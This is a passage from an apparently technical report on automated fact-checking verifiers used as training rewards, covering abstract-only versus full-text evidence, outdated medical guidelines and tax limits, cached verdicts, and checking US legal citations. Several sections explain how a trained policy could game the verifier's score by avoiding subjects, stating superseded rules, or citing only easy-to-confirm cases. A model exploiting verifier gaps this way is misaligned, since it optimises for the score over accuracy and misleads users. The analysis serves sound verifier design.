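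The abstract is accurate, but it reports how much each group changed from its own starting point. The reviewers compared the two groups' improvements, which is how to find out whether a drug works better than placebo.

The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose fatigue falls by 6 points on the drug and 3 points on placebo, each with a standard error of 2.5. Those changes are 2.4 and 1.2 standard errors from zero, so only the drug group's is statistically significant. But the difference between the groups is only 3 points, less than its standard error of about 3.5, so chance could easily explain it.

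"No difference" is a strong phrase for such a result, since a trial can be too small to detect a real benefit. Even so, a verifier should not accept the claim that methylphenidate reduces fatigue in Parkinson's disease more than placebo does. If it has only the abstract, it should leave the claim unresolved because the placebo figures are missing. A verifier that reads the abstract as DeepSeek V3 did would mark the claim as supported, and the policy would receive a full score for that claim under either default.

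### Which way models lean on abstracts alone

Sadeghi and colleagues tested how four models judge claims when given only the abstract. They used 565 claims from SCitance, a dataset of sentences that cite a paper, each labelled by whether the cited paper's abstract supports it, contradicts it or does neither.

| Model | Supported claims it recognised | Contradicted claims it recognised | Unresolved claims it recognised |
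|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 86% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | not given | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not given | 83% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5.4 was the most cautious model and answered "not enough information" for 33% of the supported claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite error, marking 34% of the unresolved claims as supported. A strict default would therefore penalise many supported claims if GPT-5.4 were the judge, while using Sonnet would reward many unresolved ones.

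Sonnet leaned the opposite way on the molecular biology claims in the ProClaim tests, where it refuted too many. ProClaim's rule for empty searches is a likely reason for the difference, since Sadeghi and colleagues simply offered "not enough information" as a third option.

### What changes when the verifier has the whole paper

Full text helps most before the verdict, when the verifier is still looking for the right paper. Wang and colleagues ran the same search over abstracts alone and over abstracts plus passages from the body of each paper. When the abstract lacked the evidence, adding body passages moved the cited paper up the ranking for 46.6% of queries and down for 8.0%. One query was the claim that amoebas without the gene *gefE* are less sensitive to a signalling molecule called DIF. The cited paper's abstract covers only the broad developmental background, so the paper ranked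 54th in the abstract-only search but first when the search included body passages.

The share of these papers that appeared in the top thousand results rose from 78% to 97%. Getting them near the top was harder. Wang and colleagues scored each query as 1 divided by the rank of the cited paper, or 0 if it was not in the top ten. The average score rose from 0.16 to 0.39, compared with 0.84 for statements that the abstract supports in detail. So a verifier that searches only abstracts will often not find the paper that would settle a claim, even if that paper is free to read.

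The effect on final answers is smaller. In an extra test, Polzak and colleagues gave models either abstracts only or the full text where available. DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8 percentage points from full text, or about 14 of the 284 questions. Most of the weakest models did better on abstracts. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a model trained for medicine, did 24.8 points better on abstracts, the largest difference, probably because it could not process whole papers well at their length.

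MedEvidence is likely to understate the value of full text. About two thirds of its studies were available only as abstracts in both conditions, and Polzak and colleagues had dropped many of the questions that the abstracts could not answer. But a model that has the full text may still use it poorly. One question concerned a trial in which pupils exposed to a Covid case took daily tests instead of isolating. The systematic review called the effect on infections uncertain, partly because many test results for staff were missing. The full paper was available, yet all 24 models gave a different answer, and DeepSeek V3 did not mention the missing results.

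DeepSciVerify first uses GPT-5.4 to check a claim against the paper's abstract. If the model returns "not enough information", the program fetches the full text, selects the two most relevant passages and passes them to GPT-4. In a test on 91 claims, GPT-5.4 reached a verdict from the abstract on 61 (67%), and 57 of those verdicts were correct. On the other 30, GPT-4 gave 13 correct verdicts and seven wrong ones, and left ten unresolved, nine of them correctly. Overall accuracy was 86.7%, against 82.2% for GPT-4 with abstracts only, a difference of about four claims.

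This is weaker evidence for using full text than it looks, because annotators based the labels on the abstracts. The abstracts already settled the 13 claims that the system got right at the second stage, so the gain came mainly from correcting GPT-5.4's excessive caution. The seven "wrong" verdicts were on claims that the abstracts left open, and some may be right if the body of the paper contains the answer. Researchers would need labels based on the full papers to measure the benefit properly.

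Another weakness of the design is that it fetches the full text only when the abstract seems inconclusive. It would not do so in a case like the methylphenidate trial, where the abstract seems to give a clear answer.

### The case for reading only abstracts

Di Bernardo and Cheeseman make the best case for stopping at the abstract. Their system reads the abstracts of papers about a gene, extracts the findings that rest on a direct experiment, and summarizes them. When they repeated the extraction with full papers for a test set of 100 genes, they got 16.2% more findings (1,075 against 925 on the 76 genes they could compare) but used about 15 times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. A second language model rated the full-text summary better for 20 genes, the abstract summary better for 24, and the two equal for 33.

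They conclude that abstracts are the right default for this task, which is probably true for a general summary of a gene. The comparison is limited, though, because they had the full text of fewer than half the cited papers, and the model that compared the summaries judged overall quality, which may not depend on the extra details in the full text.

Di Bernardo and Cheeseman also argue that reading only abstracts makes a system miss findings but doesn't make it less accurate, since a separate check flags any statement that goes beyond the abstracts. This argument works for a system that chooses what to write, but a verifier has to score claims that another model wrote, and some of those will be about details that abstracts omit. The same check would then flag a true statement about a dose or a side effect as unsupported. It would also pass a misleading statement if the abstract was misleading.

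Finding the relevant part of a full paper is also difficult. Mocan and colleagues tested whether Ref Verifier's three best passages included the evidence that annotators had marked. They included it for 98% of claims when the source was an abstract and for 68% when it was a full paper. The claims came from different datasets, so length may not explain the whole difference. In a separate test on 100 claims, their model reached 73% accuracy with the annotators' passages and 64% with the passages the tool found.

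Fetching full texts can also slow training. DeepSciVerify took a median of about two seconds to fetch a full text, but the slowest one in twenty took at least 57 seconds, compared with at least seven for abstracts. That is a serious delay for a reward like Chen's, which returns its verdicts in under five seconds. A developer can avoid some of the delay by downloading papers before training starts, but cannot know in advance which claims the policy will make.

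### Citations to real papers that have nothing to do with the claim

Asking a model to cite a paper for each verdict and checking that the paper exists does not make up for missing evidence. In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, Saqlain (2026) had two small Gemini models judge 100 biomedical claims from memory and cite supporting papers by PMID, the number PubMed gives each paper. Of the 335 PMIDs they cited, 327 belonged to real papers. A language model from another company compared the claims with the titles and abstracts of those papers and rated three of them as relevant. The PMID cited for one claim about molecules that regulate inflammation belonged to a paper on choosing eyeglasses for children.

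Almost any citation number in the right range matches some paper, so rewarding the policy for citations that exist would teach it very little about evidence. Checking relevance is much more useful. Paywalls hardly interfere with this check, because a title and an abstract are enough to rule out the eyeglasses paper. Saqlain tested the relevance judge on 50 abstracts with known answers, and it accepted 21 of the 25 that belonged to the claim and none of the 25 that did not.

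Search made the citations much better. When the models could write their own PubMed queries, about 67% of the papers they cited were relevant. They found one of the dataset's reference papers for only about 20% of the claims that had one, but this was three times the rate of a single search that used the words of the claim as the query. Accuracy was 62% for both models with their own queries, 49% and 53% with the single search, and 55% and 59% from memory. With 100 claims, none of these accuracy differences is statistically significant. When Saqlain supplied the correct abstracts, accuracy rose to 79% and 86%, a significant improvement. These results suggest that, for claims an abstract can settle, finding the right abstract is a bigger problem than reading it. They don't cover details that appear only in the full paper, because the dataset's labels also rest on abstracts.

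The type of search also changed the kind of errors the models made. With the single search, most of the abstracts were irrelevant, and the models answered "not enough information" for 59% and 70% of the claims, although only 36% had that label. When the models wrote their own queries, they found more relevant papers and gave more definite verdicts. They then gave the "not enough information" answer for only 33% and 42% of the claims labelled that way, compared with 72% and 81% after the single search. Some of the extra verdicts may be correct, because the labels refer to a few particular abstracts and the models were searching all of PubMed. But the pattern matches the Wikipedia test by Pavlíček and colleagues, in which the judge abstained far less once it could find pages on the right subject.

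## Clinical guidelines and tax rules that change before the search index does

An outdated guideline is often free to read, comes from a respected body and answers the question directly, so the verifier returns a definite verdict without any sign that the advice no longer applies. When a paper is behind a paywall, a careful verifier can at least notice that it is missing evidence.

### A vaccine schedule that changed twice in three months

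In January 2026 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention replaced the federal childhood vaccine schedule with a shorter one modelled on Denmark's. The American Academy of Pediatrics and several other groups sued the government. In mid-March a federal court halted the change, as Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reported. By 9 June, according to Techdirt, the government had appealed and President Trump was trying to bring back the Danish model by executive order.

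Suppose a model writes, "US federal guidance follows Denmark's shorter childhood vaccine schedule." The table shows what a verifier would return if it found one page and relied on it without further checks.

| Date of the check | Was the claim true? | Page found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | No | September article saying the schedule may soon change | Unresolved |
| 1 February 2026 | Yes | January report on the new schedule | Supported (right) |
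| 1 April 2026 | No | The same January report | Supported (wrong) |
| 1 April 2026 | No | March report on the court order | Refuted (right) |
| 10 June 2026 | Depends on whether the president's order counts | June report on the executive order | Could go either way |

The January report was accurate when it appeared, and in April it still matched the claim closely. A faster search index would only partly solve this problem, because it would add the March report to the search results without removing the January one.

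Page dates can mislead too. The September article, TIME magazine's *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know* (Lee, 2025), has a publication date of 19 September 2025, a modification date of 11 March 2026 and, in a newsletter advertisement on the page, the words "Last updated: August 2026". A program that picks the latest date on the page would treat the article as newer than the court order. *Recent Changes in Federal Vaccine Recommendations* (2025), an overview by the health policy organisation KFF, has a modification date of 9 February 2026, about five weeks before the court order, so it can't mention the order.

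### Why an old page is worse than no page

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 rules and recommendations that official sources had reversed, 87 of them in medicine. They asked models about each one without any documents, then again with one genuine document that supported the old answer. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without documents, but when given the outdated document, its answers to 74 of those questions no longer matched current advice. A few of the 74 may be vague rather than outdated.

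Smaller Llama and Qwen models abandoned 30% and 37% of their correct answers when simply given the document, and 66% and 75% when prompted to follow it. A verifier is closer to the second case, because its judge is normally prompted to rely on the evidence.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Gemini models on 630 patient cases whose correct answers depend on recently revised advice in BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. Without documents, the models followed the new advice in 70.9% of cases. Web search raised that rate by 4.6 percentage points, and providing the revised text raised it by 15.0. Providing the superseded text lowered every model's rate to well below what it achieved without documents.

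An outdated page affects training very differently from an empty search. Suppose an answer has three supported claims, and the policy can add the new rule, the old rule or neither. On the core of Chen's reward, F/(T+1), leaving the rule out scores 3/4. If the search finds nothing, adding either rule scores 3/5 under a strict default, so the policy learns to avoid the subject. If the search finds the outdated page, the new rule still scores 3/5 but the old one scores 4/5, so the policy learns to state the old rule. A lenient default would not help when the page is outdated, because the verifier never classes the claim as unresolved.

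### What models remember of old guidelines

A judge also draws on what it learned in training, especially when the search finds little evidence. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models remember which version of a guideline is current. The researchers linked guidelines in PubMed Central to earlier versions by the same organisation and extracted 721 differences between old and new versions. A language model turned each difference into a question with five options: the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong ones and "I don't know".

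| Model | Current | Outdated | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.6% | 27.1% | 3.6% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 chose the outdated recommendation far more often than they abstained. GPT-4o chose it least often but abstained on more than a third of the questions and gave many fewer correct answers.

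Accuracy fell gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because newer guidelines appear less often in the training text. A developer therefore can't assume that a model knows everything published before its cutoff.

When asked what the older guideline had recommended, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on the current one. In another test, they had to judge whether each recommendation held in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in fewer than 4% of cases. A verifier that relies on memory would therefore struggle with a claim such as "In 2018 the guideline recommended this drug", which matters for old patient records.

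GPT-5's accuracy on current recommendations rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one set of search tools but fell to 76.6% with another. The paper gives two scores for GPT-5 without tools, 70.7% and 79.7%, so changes of a few points are hard to interpret. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the model had found the right guideline but answered wrongly, apparently because a web search had added conflicting pages.

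A model can miss part of a change even when it has the new text. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline and asked for the current advice. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of 14 models, recognised the change in 98.0% of 1,709 cases but included all of its clinically relevant details in only 77.9%. A common error across the study was omitting a condition on who should get the treatment. The models were writing advice rather than checking it, but a judge with the same weakness would accept claims that omit such a condition.

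### A test that penalised the updated model

In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) tried to update a model's knowledge of cancer care using guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. One recent update concerns thyroid cancer that has invaded nearby tissue and can't be surgically removed. Whole-body imaging with radioactive iodine used to be routine, but the guidelines now prioritise immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment.

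The researchers looked for current recommendations that a small model, Qwen3-4B, rejected, and recorded what it would have recommended instead. They wrote training questions that contrasted the two answers, using the same patient cases in four formats. The best format, which grouped several cases with one shared list of possible answers, raised accuracy on a new test of cancer staging (how far a cancer has spread) from 57.6% to 64.8%. Giving the model retrieved documents instead of this training raised accuracy only to 59.6%.

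Huang and colleagues describe the answer key for the most common type of lung cancer in MedGUIDE, an older test, as largely outdated. The liver cancer guideline behind another part of the test had not changed.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Liver cancer, guideline unchanged | 63.1% | 82.1% |
| Lung cancer, outdated answer key | 32.7% | 23.2% |
| Lung cancer staging, current answer key | 44.8% | 58.4% |

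Using the outdated key as a reward would have pushed a model back towards the old guidance. This explanation is uncertain, however, because the two lung cancer tests contain different questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the supposedly outdated one. Either the large models reproduce the old standard very well, or the key is less outdated than Huang and colleagues believe.

Outdated answer keys are a problem outside medicine too. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) checked the reference answers in three sets of questions about fast-changing facts and attributed 86% of the annotation errors to changes since the annotators wrote the answers. A developer who tests a verifier against old answers can therefore mistake a correct verdict for an error.

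### Requiring a quotation from the new guideline

A model asked whether newer guidance exists may answer from faulty memory. *SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requires proof when it marks a claim as outdated. The system answers questions about breast and prostate cancer from 57 documents by the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), which updates its guidelines on a rolling schedule. After the system writes an answer, a separate model call checks whether the answer gives priority to the latest version. If this check marks a claim as outdated, it must quote the superseding passage word for word, or the program discards the mark.

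ASCO's 2019 update on tests for early breast cancer changed the chemotherapy threshold for many patients. An automated checker would have to quote the 2019 text to mark advice from the 2016 version as outdated.

Kumar and colleagues tested the system on 315 questions whose answers two clinicians had reviewed or rewritten. One group of questions mentions an outdated standard alongside the current one, and another calls for explanations that patients can understand. The researchers also turned off the temporal check for two of the underlying models.

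| Questions and model | Check off: fully correct / wrong | Check on: fully correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old versus current, DeepSeek-R1 | 55.6% / 6.5% | 50.9% / 9.3% |
| Old versus current, Llama 3.3 70B | 46.3% / 9.3% | 44.4% / 9.3% |
| For patients, DeepSeek-R1 | 52.8% / 26.4% | 61.1% / 5.6% |
| For patients, Llama 3.3 70B | 33.3% / 0.0% | 34.7% / 0.0% |

With DeepSeek-R1, the check greatly reduced wrong answers to patients. It did not help on the questions about old and current standards, where one would expect the largest benefit, although the differences there amount to only a few answers. The paper doesn't report how many of the claims the check marked as outdated were actually outdated, so the check's accuracy is unknown.

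The quotation rule prevents correct claims from being wrongly flagged, but it can't solve index lag. If the new guideline isn't yet in the collection, the system has no passage to quote, and the outdated claim passes. Kumar and colleagues add that their system misses updates that change a recommendation only implicitly.

### Lists of replaced documents

A developer can instead give the judge a list of which documents have replaced which. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with 48 replacements among internet technical standards, whose publisher keeps a complete list. Each judge saw an answer that cited the old standard, and the titles, dates and summaries of both standards. When also given the correct entry from the list, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations.

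The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the list, so that it described 24 replaced standards as still in force.

| Judge | Caught without a list | With the incomplete list | With the incomplete list and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete list than with no list, and in 75 of the 77 misses the judge flagged no problem at all. Changing the entry from "in force" to "no replacement recorded" prevented few of the additional misses. A warning that the list might omit replacements worked well for three of the four judges but also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5, for instance, wrongly marked 8 of 48 standards as replaced when a newer document had only amended them.

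The test covers internet standards and only 24 gaps, so the exact rates may not carry over to medicine or tax. Still, lists of current guidelines are rarely complete, and a developer who uses one should tell the judge about the gaps.

### When current authorities disagree

Dates don't help when two authorities give different advice at the same time. In August 2025, the AAP recommended Covid vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months. Since May, the CDC had left the decision for healthy children to parents and their doctors. The claim "All healthy one-year-olds should get a Covid vaccine" matched the AAP's advice but went beyond the CDC's.

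A claim that names its source is easy to check. "The AAP recommends Covid vaccination for all one-year-olds" was true whatever the CDC advised. For a claim that names no source, it is most useful to give a separate verdict of "authorities disagree", with each body's position and its date. "Unresolved" would suggest a lack of evidence, and a strict default would then treat the position of the paediatricians' own society as an error. Always following the federal government would have reversed the verdict on the vaccine schedule twice in about three months in early 2026, even if the medical evidence stayed the same.

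In training, the developer could give full credit to answers that attribute each recommendation to its source, and less to answers that present disputed advice as settled. The attributions would also make the model's claims easier to verify.

The main objection is that any organisation can create a disagreement by publishing advice. The developer therefore has to decide in advance whose advice counts for each kind of claim. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S* explains that the CDC's advisers traditionally influenced whether insurance would cover a vaccine. A claim about coverage may therefore depend on federal decisions even where doctors follow the AAP.

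Some disagreements disappear once the claim names a country. Bergamaschi and colleagues also tested 731 pairs of cases in which the US and international editions of BMJ Best Practice differ. Without documents, the models scored 11.1 points higher on the US versions. Giving them the matching edition reduced the gap to 5.4 points.

### A limit that changes on 1 January

Tax rules have clearer dates. In November 2025, the US tax authority announced that the standard limit on employees' contributions to 401(k) retirement plans would rise from $23,500 to $24,500 for 2026. The claim "The limit is $23,500" therefore became false on 1 January 2026, even if no page changed that day. For several weeks before that, the newest pages gave a figure that did not yet apply, so a verifier that always relied on the latest page would have been wrong too.

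Hu and colleagues found that earlier tests with conflicting documents don't reveal this weakness, because nearly all the misleading pages are older than the correct one, so choosing the newest is enough. Their own test adds newer pages that answer a slightly different question, such as one about the United States when the question is about the world, and old information that an unreliable site has republished with a recent date.

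A better approach is to give each claim the date on which it should hold. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,913 Japanese claims in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. For example, the claim that the government has announced no decision to abolish the ¥1.1 million gift-tax exemption in 2024 is labelled true as of 15 February 2026. However, adding the date to the prompt significantly changed the scores of only three of six models.

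Models handle outdated advice much better if they are told when it stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document and dated the question either before or after the rule changed. Changing the date alone made little difference. When the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 to 50, depending on the wording. Smaller models improved less. This works only if someone knows the end date, and a newly superseded page rarely includes it.

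### Stored pages and cached verdicts

Developers often store web pages or finished verdicts and reuse them to save time and money. Baichuan-M3's training, for example, used a cache of verdicts. Stored evidence goes out of date even if the search engine is current. *CAAFC* (2026) compared evidence stored in two fact-checking datasets with new Google results, focusing on claims where the two differed in time. In every such case, a majority of three language models preferred the new results. Because these cases were selected, the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

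A cache adds to the search index's delay. Suppose the index picks up a new rule 14 days after it takes effect, and the cache keeps each verdict for 30 days. A verdict stored just before the index catches up stays in use until day 44. If the cache never expires, the error lasts for the whole training run. This error also has a stronger effect than random mistakes because it favours the old rule every time, while random mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons.

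Expiry dates on stored verdicts limit the harm from outdated sources, and storing the date of each source lets the developer delete verdicts that rest on a superseded page. Ranking search results partly by date reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in Ahmed's tests, provided that the dates were accurate. The TIME article shows why a program can't simply take the dates from the page.

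The best expiry date for a cached verdict depends on how the claim is worded. "The 401(k) limit for 2025 was $23,500" stays true, so its verdict can remain in the cache, while the verdict on "The limit is $23,500" should have expired on 31 December 2025. Clinical guidelines rarely include a replacement date, so the developer has to choose a short expiry period or check the issuing body's website for updates before reusing a verdict.

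## Court decisions missing from free databases

When a model cites a court decision, a verifier has to check that the decision exists and that it supports the model's statement. American court decisions are in the public domain, but no free collection holds them all. A verifier that relies on free sources will therefore fail to find some real decisions, and must distinguish them from decisions the model made up.

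### How American courts publish their decisions

Lawyers cite a decision by its place in a reporter, a series of printed volumes of court decisions. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) explains the format with *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*'s second series, and the cited passage is on page 767. The brackets give the court, here the federal appeals court for the territory called the Tenth Circuit, and the year.

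A new decision has no volume or page number until the printed book comes out. *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law* (Palin, 2026) describes how the nonprofit that runs CourtListener deals with the delay. About 200 programs copy decisions from court websites almost as soon as they appear, and the project later scans the printed volumes to add the page numbers. It hoped to scan 2.5 million pages by autumn 2026 to fill a gap that starts in 2018, and had scanned just over 200,000 by April. About 20 states avoid the problem with neutral citations, which the court itself assigns to each decision.

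Most federal appeals decisions never appear in the *Federal Reporter*. According to U.S. Courts' *Table B-12*, the regional appeals courts left 85.9% of their decisions unpublished in the year to 30 September 2025, with shares ranging from 61.9% in the First Circuit to 92.2% in the Ninth. Many of these decisions are online, but Brown, Ford and colleagues (2022) note in *Is Unpublished Unequal?* that they set no precedent and typically give abbreviated reasons. Lawyers may cite them, but a model that writes "the Ninth Circuit has established" based on one overstates the law, even if it describes the outcome correctly. A verifier that checks only whether the decision exists would accept the statement.

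Lawyers often cite an unpublished decision by its number in a commercial database, such as "2006 WL 644442" in Westlaw, a subscription service. A search for that number in a free database can fail even when the database holds the decision.

Some decisions are missing from the paid databases too. In *Missing Decisions*, McAlister (2021) looked at roughly 34,000 federal appeals decisions from a twelve-month period and found that about 27% were not on Westlaw, Lexis or Bloomberg Law. One of them was *Jones v. Gelb* (2017), in which the First Circuit let a prisoner's claim go ahead against an officer who allegedly pepper-sprayed him while he sat in full restraints. McAlister argues that the decision at least clarified the law in that circuit. These figures are almost ten years old, so the share may have changed.

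### What the federal courts charge for their own records

All the decisions that McAlister counted as missing were available on PACER, the federal courts' online record system. PACER makes "opinions" free, but the First Circuit had issued some decisions as "judgments", which are not free. The commercial databases do not routinely pay to collect these judgments.

PACER charges 10 cents a page, up to $3 for a document such as a judgment or a brief. It also charges for each page of search results, without a cap, even when the search finds nothing. The price will rise to 12 cents a page for five years, according to PACER's *Temporary Fee Increase Effective Jan. 1, 2027* (2026). Users whose charges total $30 or less in a quarter pay nothing, and that limit will rise to $40.

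These fees hardly matter to a person who checks a few citations, but they add up in training. Checking 100,000 citations on PACER, with one page of search results and one ten-page document for each, would cost $110,000 at the current price and $132,000 from January. Checking an invented case also costs money, because PACER charges for searches that find nothing. The developer can avoid the search fee when a citation includes the court's own case number, which leads straight to the file. Courts can also exempt academic researchers and nonprofits from the fees on request.

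### What an empty search means in CourtListener and in Canada

CourtListener has copied much of the free material. Price (2017), in *Free Law Project Announces Every Free PACER Opinion Now Available on CourtListener.com*, reported that the Free Law Project had collected about 3.4 million orders and opinions from PACER in nearly a year. The project now says the collection has more than nine million decisions, including over 99.9% of published precedential case law.

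CourtListener's coverage is less complete for checking citations than the 99.9% figure suggests. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appeals briefs, and CourtListener's lookup failed for 2,854 of them, or about 10%. Most of these were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Both figures can be right, because the 99.9% covers only precedential decisions and the lookup can fail on a decision that CourtListener holds under another identifier.

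An empty lookup is therefore stronger evidence against some kinds of citation than others. Suppose that 90% of a model's case citations are real, and that a lookup can confirm a citation but never refute it. If the lookup finds 99% of real citations, which is plausible for older volumes of the main reporters, an empty result lowers the chance that the case is real from 90% to about 8%. If it finds only 5%, which is plausible for Westlaw numbers, the chance stays at about 90%. A verifier should check the form of the citation before drawing any conclusion from an empty result.

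Cited cases are much easier to check in Canada. CanLII, a nonprofit that belongs to the country's law societies, offers free access to judgments from all Canadian courts. Its coverage is generally complete for cases decided after 2001, so an empty search for a recent case is good evidence that the citation is wrong. Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian ruling that checking whether a cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". The ruling's own citation, 2025 HRTO 2715 at paragraph 37, gives the year, the tribunal, a serial number and a paragraph, so nobody needs a printed book to find the passage.

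### A test with five kinds of citation error

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a test of how well AI systems find false citations. Of its 1,300 short texts, 1,000 are excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before language models could have written them. The researchers put errors into half of the excerpts. The other 300 texts are statements by language models about what a case decided, and only 42 of those are correct.

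Five models worked as agents, choosing each next step themselves for up to 30 steps per text. They could look up a citation in CourtListener, search its collection by keyword, read a decision and search the web. After each step, the agent updated a list that marked every citation, quotation and legal statement as correct, hallucinated or pending. The researchers also tested Claude Code, which used its built-in workflow and had access to CourtListener and the web.

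The models are not the newest. The GPT-5 version dates from August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which ran in Claude Code, from 2026.

In the table, precision is the share of flagged passages that contained an error, and recall is the share of errors that the system found. The last column covers 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find.

| System | Precision | Recall | Flagged among the 132 correct citations |
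|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 84.4% | 33 (25.0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 66.9% | 87 (65.9%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | 65.0% | 82 (62.1%) |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 14 (10.9%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.1% | 55.1% | 54 (40.9%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 41.1% | 61 (46.2%) |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code missed more errors but raised far fewer false alarms. Precision would probably be lower on ordinary legal documents, because about a quarter of the citations in the test contain an error. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft legal documents, 6.6% of its citations were to nonexistent cases or gave the wrong case name.

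Access to search made some models less precise, probably because each failed lookup gave them a new reason to call a real citation false. Gemini's recall rose from 43.5% without tools to 66.9% with them, but its precision fell from 25.3% to 16.9%. Qwen3.6-27B's precision fell from 45.9% to 28.9%. GPT-5 improved on both measures.

### Real cases that the lookup could not find

Gemini and GPT-5 handled the coverage gap differently. Gemini flagged two thirds of the 132 citations as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 33, confirmed 40 through other sources and left another 33 unresolved after an inconclusive search. It never checked most of the remaining 26, usually because their citation formats were unusual.

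One of the citations GPT-5 confirmed was *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, an unpublished decision by a South Carolina federal court. CourtListener's lookup returned nothing for the number. A web search then found a document from a later case in a Pennsylvania federal court that cited the decision by the same number. Google Scholar had no match either, but GPT-5 correctly did not treat that as a reason to doubt the citation.

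A recent filing that repeats a citation may have copied it from a chatbot, since Liu and colleagues count more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. An older document, or one that a judge wrote, is better evidence. A second document that mentions *Walters* confirms that the case exists but may not show what the court decided, so any claim the model's answer makes about the ruling can remain unresolved after the citation has passed.

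All 132 citations are correct, so a perfect verifier would give them full marks. Their score here depends as much on the choice of verifier as on the default for unresolved citations. With GPT-5 as the verifier, the strict default credits only the 40 confirmed citations (30%). Excluding unresolved citations gives 40 out of 73 (55%), and the lenient default credits the 99 citations that GPT-5 did not flag (75%). With Gemini, even the lenient default can credit at most 45 of the 132, because Gemini marked the rest false.

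A policy that trains on such scores can raise its score by citing famous cases from the main reporters, since those are the easiest to confirm. This is partly desirable, because a lawyer would normally prefer a published precedent to an unpublished decision on the same point. But many disputes depend on narrow questions that only a trial court or an unpublished appeals decision has addressed, and for those the policy would learn to cite a less relevant case or none. The change could be large, judging by the drafting experiment, where other decisions had cited the typical case chosen by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for the typical case chosen by the GPT-4o version with the most varied choices.

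Claude Code's 14 false alarms are a good result, but the test doesn't show how many invented Westlaw citations it would accept. Liu and colleagues never altered a citation that CourtListener lacked, so none of the false citations has an invented Westlaw number. A system that accepted every Westlaw number unchecked would get all of these 132 citations right. Real filings do contain false Westlaw numbers. In one Pennsylvania case, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* as 2019 WL 1396975, which belongs to an unrelated New York case. Claude Code might miss an error like this, because it often searched for the decision's content and did not check the number.

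### Why page citations were the hardest to check

The share of errors that each system found varied greatly with the type of error.

| Error | Example of the change | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A reporter that doesn't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th" | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | *Cinel v. Connick* becomes *Boone v. Vinson* | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
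| Wrong page | Page 514 becomes page 511 | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | "falls within" becomes "resides within" | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
| Misstated ruling | The text credits the case with a rule it doesn't contain | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |

The perfect scores for non-existent citations are partly due to the researchers' use of made-up reporters, which a model can reject without a search if it recognizes the real ones. But the citations that chatbots invent usually have a plausible reporter, volume and page.

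Wrong page numbers are difficult to detect because a free copy of a decision often lacks the page numbers of the printed book. In one excerpt, a brief quoted two phrases from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, a Supreme Court decision, and cited pages 608–09 of a commercial reporter. GPT-5 found both phrases in CourtListener's copy but left the pages unconfirmed, because that copy was the version the Court first released, without the reporter's page numbers. The wrong pages in the test also fall within the right decision, so checking the case name and reporter citation doesn't reveal the error.

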